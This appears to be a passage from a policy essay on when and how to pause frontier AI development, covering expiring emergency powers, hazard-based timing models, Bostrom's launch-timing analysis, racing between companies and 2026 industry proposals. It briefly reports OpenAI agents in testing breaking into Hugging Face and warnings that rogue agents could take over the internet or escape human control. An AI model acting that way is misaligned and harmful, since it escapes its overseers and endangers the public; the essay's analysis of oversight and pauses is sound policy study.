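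The critics have a point that a trigger which leads mainly to monitoring and reports doesn't do what the 2023 promise did. But a harsher consequence would have given Anthropic a strong reason to keep its estimate at 1.97. OpenAI instead requires a halt, but only at a fivefold speed-up, on a different measure. It is hard to make a trigger both early and severe when the same company sets it, takes the measurement and suffers the consequence. Having someone else take the measurement, with the right to publish the result, would help more than choosing a better threshold.

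### Powers that lapse unless renewed

Setting a trigger is difficult partly because a single decision has to justify a long halt. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman instead proposed a series of votes that would let governments act quickly after a terrorist attack without keeping emergency powers for years. A president could declare an emergency alone, but only for a week or two. A majority of the legislature could then extend it for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60 percent of the votes, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent.

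Under this scheme, the emergency ends automatically unless its supporters keep winning votes to extend it, so nobody has to prove that the danger is over. After about six months, a little over a fifth of the legislature can end it. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension needs a majority and later ones need 60 percent.

An overseer that can order a halt could benefit from the same design. A halt that expires automatically is closer to a reversible suspension than to a permanent ban, so starting one requires less evidence. It would also have given the FAA's managers a way to ground the 737 MAX in March 2019 without implying that they were sure.

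David Cole objected most strongly to the powers in Ackerman's plan, which would have let the government detain people for weeks without evidence against them. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge doubted that a country needs a special constitutional regime for emergencies. Another worry is that requiring a larger majority for each extension won't restrain a frightened legislature. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French National Assembly extended a state of emergency by 551 votes to 6. After the attack in Nice the following July, it did so again by 489 to 26. Both votes would have met the plan's highest threshold, and the emergency lasted almost two years.

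A halt on AI seems at least as likely to end too early as to last too long. Support for a halt tends to fade when nothing bad happens, even if the halt is the reason. A rule that lets a fifth of the voters end the halt could bring back a real danger within months. Automatic expiry works best if researchers can study the halted system safely, so that voters have new evidence each time. It doesn't help with a power that is gone after one use, such as an insider's disclosure.

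### Having to explain inaction

An overseer can also keep full discretion but be required to explain why it hasn't used the power when a written condition is met. The Bank of England works under a similar rule. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below its target, the governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and what the bank will do. The letter doesn't commit the bank to any particular interest rate.

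Requiring the overseer to either order a halt or explain in writing why not works well when the trigger is only a rough guide. After a false alarm, the overseer only has to write a letter, so the trigger can be set low enough to give early warning. The duty to explain also makes it harder for the overseer to delay without ever deciding to, as the FAA may have done after the first 737 MAX crash.

American banking law includes two such duties alongside its triggers. Supervisors who leave a bank open after the 90 days must document why another course is better than closing it. If a failure causes a large loss to the insurance fund, an inspector general must investigate the cause and review how the supervisors handled the bank. That review comes too late for the failed bank, but it may help supervisors handle the next one better.

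Explanations can also become routine, as when the Bank of England's governor wrote letter after letter while inflation stayed far above target in 2022 and 2023. Some explanations can't safely be made public. A supervisor who announces why a weak bank is still open may start a run on it, and an AI regulator who describes the evidence may identify the insider who supplied it. In those cases the explanation should go to someone who can see all the evidence and has the authority to respond.

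Anthropic's risk reports come close to a duty of this kind. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows that an outside reader can reject an explanation. It found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to look after its public mission, has been able to request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. But METR cannot halt anything, and by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

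## When to pause AI development

Anthropic's threshold applies only to Anthropic, which also decides what to do once the threshold is met. A pause by the whole industry would be a much larger step, and its supporters disagree about when it should start. Some want it as soon as possible, while others would wait until AI systems are close to doing AI research on their own.

Supporters of an early pause worry mainly about speed. If AI systems start to improve their successors, the most dangerous ones could appear within months of each other, while a government may need a year or more to pass a law, hire inspectors and reach an agreement with other countries. People and businesses also depend more on AI every year, so a later halt would do more harm. And because current systems are weaker than future ones will be, less can go wrong during an early pause.

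Researchers would probably make better use of a late pause than an early one. They could study the dangerous systems themselves instead of guessing what they will be like, and more capable AI could help them. Better evidence of the danger might also have persuaded more people by then. Stopping early delays the benefits of better AI and uses up the lead that the more careful developers have over the rest.

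### State hazard and step hazard

Going slower doesn't reduce every kind of danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds in 2014, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses them to work out when a pause helps. State hazard comes from keeping an existing model in use, and it grows with every month the model runs. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far a developer advances, not how long that takes. Similarly, a mountaineer who climbs slowly still faces the risk of each stretch (step hazard) and spends more days exposed to the risks of being high up (state hazard).

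The main reason to slow down or pause is to give researchers time to make later systems safer. A pause stops the step hazard only until development resumes, and the current model stays in use in the meantime. A slowdown in which nobody learns anything therefore makes a catastrophe more likely.

The model covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Three quarters of that risk comes in the last three months, when AI is strongest and improves fastest.

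### What a month is worth

The net benefit of pausing for one month is

mA − w

A month's pause is worthwhile if mA is larger than w. A is the hazard still ahead, m is the fraction of all later hazard removed by the safety knowledge researchers gain in that month, and w is the hazard of staying with the current model for the month.

Hazards from different months add up to a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a total of 1.386, and at the first milestone all of that is still ahead. Safety research at its usual pace removes about 8 percent of later hazard a month, which makes m about 0.086. Standing still adds only 0.002, because the first model is not very dangerous. The value of a month is then

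0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117

so a one-month pause removes about a twelfth of the total hazard.

Developers could learn faster by moving the computing power used to build stronger models into safety research. Safety researchers would have eleven times as much of it, but their knowledge would grow only 2.16 times as fast because of diminishing returns. Twelve months of this would cut the hazard ahead from 1.386 to 0.149, while the pause itself would add 0.011. The total of 0.160 corresponds to a 15 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent without the pause.

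A pause becomes less useful as development goes on, because less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce and the model in use during the pause is more dangerous. If safety research continues only at its usual pace, a pause that starts after month 15.9 makes a catastrophe more likely.

At the first milestone, a pause is worthwhile if a month of research removes more than w/A, or about 0.2 percent, of later hazard. By month 15.9, a month of research has to remove about 8 percent. An early pause can therefore be worthwhile even if safety research is much less productive. But the formula counts only the risk of catastrophe and leaves out the benefits of better AI that a pause would delay.

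### When a later start is better

These figures are based on two assumptions, that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its results apply fully to every later model. Supporters of a late pause doubt both. The next table shows how the best time for a twelve-month pause changes if they are right.

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
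|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All of it | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All of it | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half of it | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half of it | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

The best time to start the pause moves much later only if safety research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge also stops being useful. Even then, starting nine months too early raises the risk by only about three percentage points, while starting about four months too late, in month 13.5, raises it by almost five.

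A regulator who caps the monthly hazard can force developers into that late start. In the version of the model used for the last row, a cap of 0.15 a month produces the narrow window described earlier, which opens in month 13.5. Starting sooner would make a catastrophe less likely overall, but the final models would exceed the cap. With a cap of 0.30, the window opens in month 8.5 and includes the best start time. With a cap of 0.05, no start time complies, because even an immediate pause would have to last almost three years and the developers' lead lasts only one year.

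Developers could meet a strict cap by giving safety research more computing power after the pause as well. Their computing power doubles every six months, so a developer that waits a year can repeat its original research programme with an eighth of its capacity instead of half. Giving all the spare capacity to safety research lowers the risk to 8 percent, even if that research is only 69 percent as productive as the model normally assumes. But customers would get no service for two and a half years.

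### The judgements behind the figures

The main inputs are unmeasured assumptions from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. In the example, development at full speed would take 18 months and carry a 75 percent risk, and good regulation could cut the risk to around 40 percent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats that regulation as a twelve-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to bring the risk down to 40 percent.

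The model can't show that pausing works, because it assumes that a year's pause nearly halves the risk. It is more useful for deciding when to pause, if pausing works. People who think AI is less dangerous than the model assumes can still use its dates, since scaling down all the hazards makes a pause less valuable but doesn't change the best month to start. Many would scale them down a lot. Surveys of AI researchers report median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent.

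In this model, "early" is measured from the point when AI fully automates software engineering, so an immediate pause starts at that milestone. Someone who wants to pause before then needs a further argument, for example that nobody will recognise the milestone in time.

### A short pause at the end

Bostrom now favours a pause that starts much later. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it is launched successfully. If the only options were to launch today or never, launching would lengthen their lives on average as long as the chance of it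 killing everyone was below 97 percent.

Developers can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. In the model, about one in 40 people now alive die during each year of waiting, so another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than roughly one or two percentage points. For a system with a 50 percent risk today, Bostrom's formula gives these delays:

| Share of the remaining risk that a year of research removes | Best delay before launch |
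|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

Delays are longest when research moves at an intermediate speed. If it is very slow, waiting achieves too little, and if it is very fast, developers soon have no reason to keep waiting.

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Before a system is ready to launch, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it is ready, Bostrom expects a "safety windfall", because researchers can test the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. He expects progress to be very fast for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then slower as researchers run out of tractable problems.

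In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to pause for some months or a few years just before launch. In some, developers should even hurry to build the system so that the windfall comes sooner. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can keep testing the system, he recommends launching early when it keeps passing and waiting longer when it keeps failing, rather than fixing the length of the pause in advance.

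The main difference between Bostrom's model and the one in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is when a catastrophe can happen. Bostrom assumes it can happen only at launch, so researchers can safely study the finished system before then. The other paper assumes it can happen while developers are still building and using the system, with most of the danger coming before Bostrom's pause would begin. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, so keeping a system unreleased doesn't necessarily contain it. A much more capable system would probably be harder to contain, which is a reason to pause before the last large step in capability, even if researchers would learn more by pausing after it.

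### Whose lives count

Bostrom deliberately counts only people now alive, and leaves future generations to later work. But a catastrophe would also prevent those generations from being born. About 62 million people now die each year. If a catastrophe would prevent a trillion future lives, and each life counts equally, a year's delay would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk by only 0.006 percentage points. Bostrom accepts that very long delays can be best if future lives count, as he argued in 2003.

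The highest acceptable risk also depends on how much longer superintelligence would let people live. If it raised their remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk for launching today rather than never would fall from 97 to 33 percent. The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient agrees to an operation, but a developer who launched a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who would refuse it.

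Bostrom is right that delay does harm and the old and the sick would bear most of it. Counting future generations mainly affects how long a pause should last. If researchers learn fastest once the system exists, that is a good time to pause whether or not we count future generations. His advice to hurry before then is harder to defend, because its main benefit goes to people now alive, while future generations would share the extra risk.

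### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Development might move to less careful countries, or to military programmes that the rules exempt. A temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban without anyone choosing one. And if chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, AI capabilities could jump suddenly when the pause ends, a problem known as overhang.

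Overhang could make a pause either safer or more dangerous. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by about five percentage points even if nobody learns anything, because developers return with more computing power and spend less time with each dangerous model. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk. These figures depend on the assumption that a rapid jump is no more dangerous than the same progress made slowly, which people who worry about overhang would dispute.

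Bostrom considers a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer pauses alone and uses up some of its lead. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. He estimates that any current lead is a few months, so the pause couldn't last long.

### A speed limit instead of a halt

Koh and Sanguanmoo would replace a single decision to halt with a series of smaller ones. Under their adaptive speed limit, a regulator uses the evidence so far to decide in each period how far a company may scale up a technology. The company can choose to stay below the limit.

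For example, a regulator might let a company double the size of its system every six months as long as the latest tests go well. If they go badly, the regulator leaves the limit where it is for another six months, which amounts to a short pause. Setting the limit too high does more lasting damage than setting it too low, because the regulator can raise it later but, in the model, nobody can scale the technology back down.

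Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this kind of limit gives the best possible worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned privately, or how much more risk the company is willing to take than the rest of society. The limit stops a company from going too fast, and a company that goes slower than the limit probably has a reason for caution. Since the company cares less than society about the possible harm, a reason that is good enough for the company is good enough for society. On average, the result is at least as good as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly.

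The second result is about whether a regulator will keep its promises. The owners on the flood plain built houses because they expected the government to give in later. A regulator with an adaptive speed limit has no reason to give in, because at every point the limit is still the best policy from then on. No other rule with the same worst-case guarantee has this property. The adaptive limit therefore avoids the problem Anthropic had with its 2023 promise to pause.

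The model has only one company, though, so slowing down never lets a rival take the lead. It also assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society and can enforce the limit. In practice, many small decisions would give companies many chances to lobby for a slightly higher limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

They also write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause now seems premature, because more powerful systems had done no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. But the attack doesn't make the letter better timed, since researchers in 2023 could not have studied agents that didn't exist yet.

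### A pause now or a pause on a condition

People who want to pause as soon as possible often argue that there could be a second pause later. The precedent of the first may make a second politically possible, but a country that pauses alone loses some of its lead each time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up could take longer than the lead itself partly because Chinese companies would have fewer American advances to copy or steal. If the leader had a year, a three-month pause now would leave nine months for later.

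A limited lead is a good argument for a conditional pause, which starts only when AI systems reach an agreed level of danger. But a conditional pause can easily start too late. In the 18-month scenario, developers cover the second half of the distance between the two milestones in about three months. If a trigger gives six months' warning and inspections take a year to set up, a government that begins preparing when the trigger is met will be six months late.

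A government can avoid much of this problem by preparing now and deciding later. In 1976, for example, the American government could have ordered the swine flu vaccine without yet injecting anyone. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while building the ability to regulate competently if they need to. The think tank IFP wants the United States to use its AI talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Some supporters of a worldwide halt also want to first build the technical and legal means of enforcing it.

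Preparation alone doesn't determine when to act, and the officials of 1976 never agreed on what would change their minds. A plan for a conditional pause therefore needs written conditions for starting the pause as well as trained inspectors. If a government is unlikely to pause when those conditions are met, the case for pausing early is much stronger, because an early pause may be the only one that happens.

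### Stopping together

If the main rivals stopped together, none would lose its lead, and the pause could last longer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the 18-month scenario to three competing companies. If they followed a common rule that served only their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 percent instead of 75 percent.

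Companies race because a company that speeds up improves its chance of winning the market, while its rivals share the extra danger. If only one company slows to the pace a common rule would set, the others slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than it would if they all followed the rule.

Companies may fail to stop even if they would all prefer to. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep advancing until the danger is high enough that each wants to stop if the other does too. If each can immediately see the other stop, both stop before the danger grows much further. If they find out only after a delay, a company that stops may fall behind before its rival responds, so both may keep racing until disaster strikes.

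Faster monitoring doesn't always help. If two companies only partly trust each other, and each knows it would soon find out that the other had stopped, each may wait for the other to stop first, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Monitoring must be even faster before both are willing to stop. An agreement to pause therefore needs inspections that detect cheating quickly and some reason for each side to believe that the other wants to stop.

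At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that it would be better for the world, but thought it would be very hard to enforce.

### The proposals and objections of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wanted the means to buy time if society needed it, but didn't ask for a pause. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Another signatory, Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

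The AI Futures Project proposed four possible rules for American companies. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. The second would reserve at least 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so a company that disguised other work as safety research would be giving that work to its competitors. The third would ban companies from using a model for AI research until about nine months after it was trained. The fourth would require each company to keep its chance of causing an existential catastrophe below perhaps 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors.

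The AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap and thinks the cap would be best if governments could run it well. It wants developers to slow down most near the end, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI could help with safety research. But a cap depends on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked.

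*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is less favourable to slowing down late. It tests versions of these rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Reserving computing power for safety and customers always lowered the risk, by between 15 and 71 percentage points. A longer version of the ban on using new models for research lowered the risk by as much as 36 points under some assumptions, but raised it by as much as 12 under others because developers spend more time with the most dangerous models. Slowing down late is worthwhile if safety research becomes much more productive as AI improves, which the AI Futures Project expects but nobody has yet shown.

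On September 12, the heads of the leading AI companies publicly supported slowing AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei published an essay that morning, and that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours. Amodei warned that rogue AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six months. He did not call for a halt, and wrote that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

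David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, objected that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. This is a good argument against a long pause by the United States alone, especially an early one. It is much weaker against a slowdown that is shorter than the American lead, or one that China joins.

Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their support would prove to be either a "bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to get rules that favour them) or an election-season stunt. Gan's results suggest a more innocent reason for not slowing down, since a company that does so alone loses ground and achieves little. But a company with even a small lead could show it was serious by giving up part of that lead.

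OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that governments, not any single company, should decide the pace of AI through democratic processes. This is reasonable in principle, but it gives every company a reason to continue at full speed until a government acts.

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House's accord on superintelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. The audits may lead to better safety work, but each company gains as much as before by developing AI faster, so in Gan's model the race continues. The accord could make a later pause easier to enforce, because auditors already working inside the companies could check whether they had stopped training new models.
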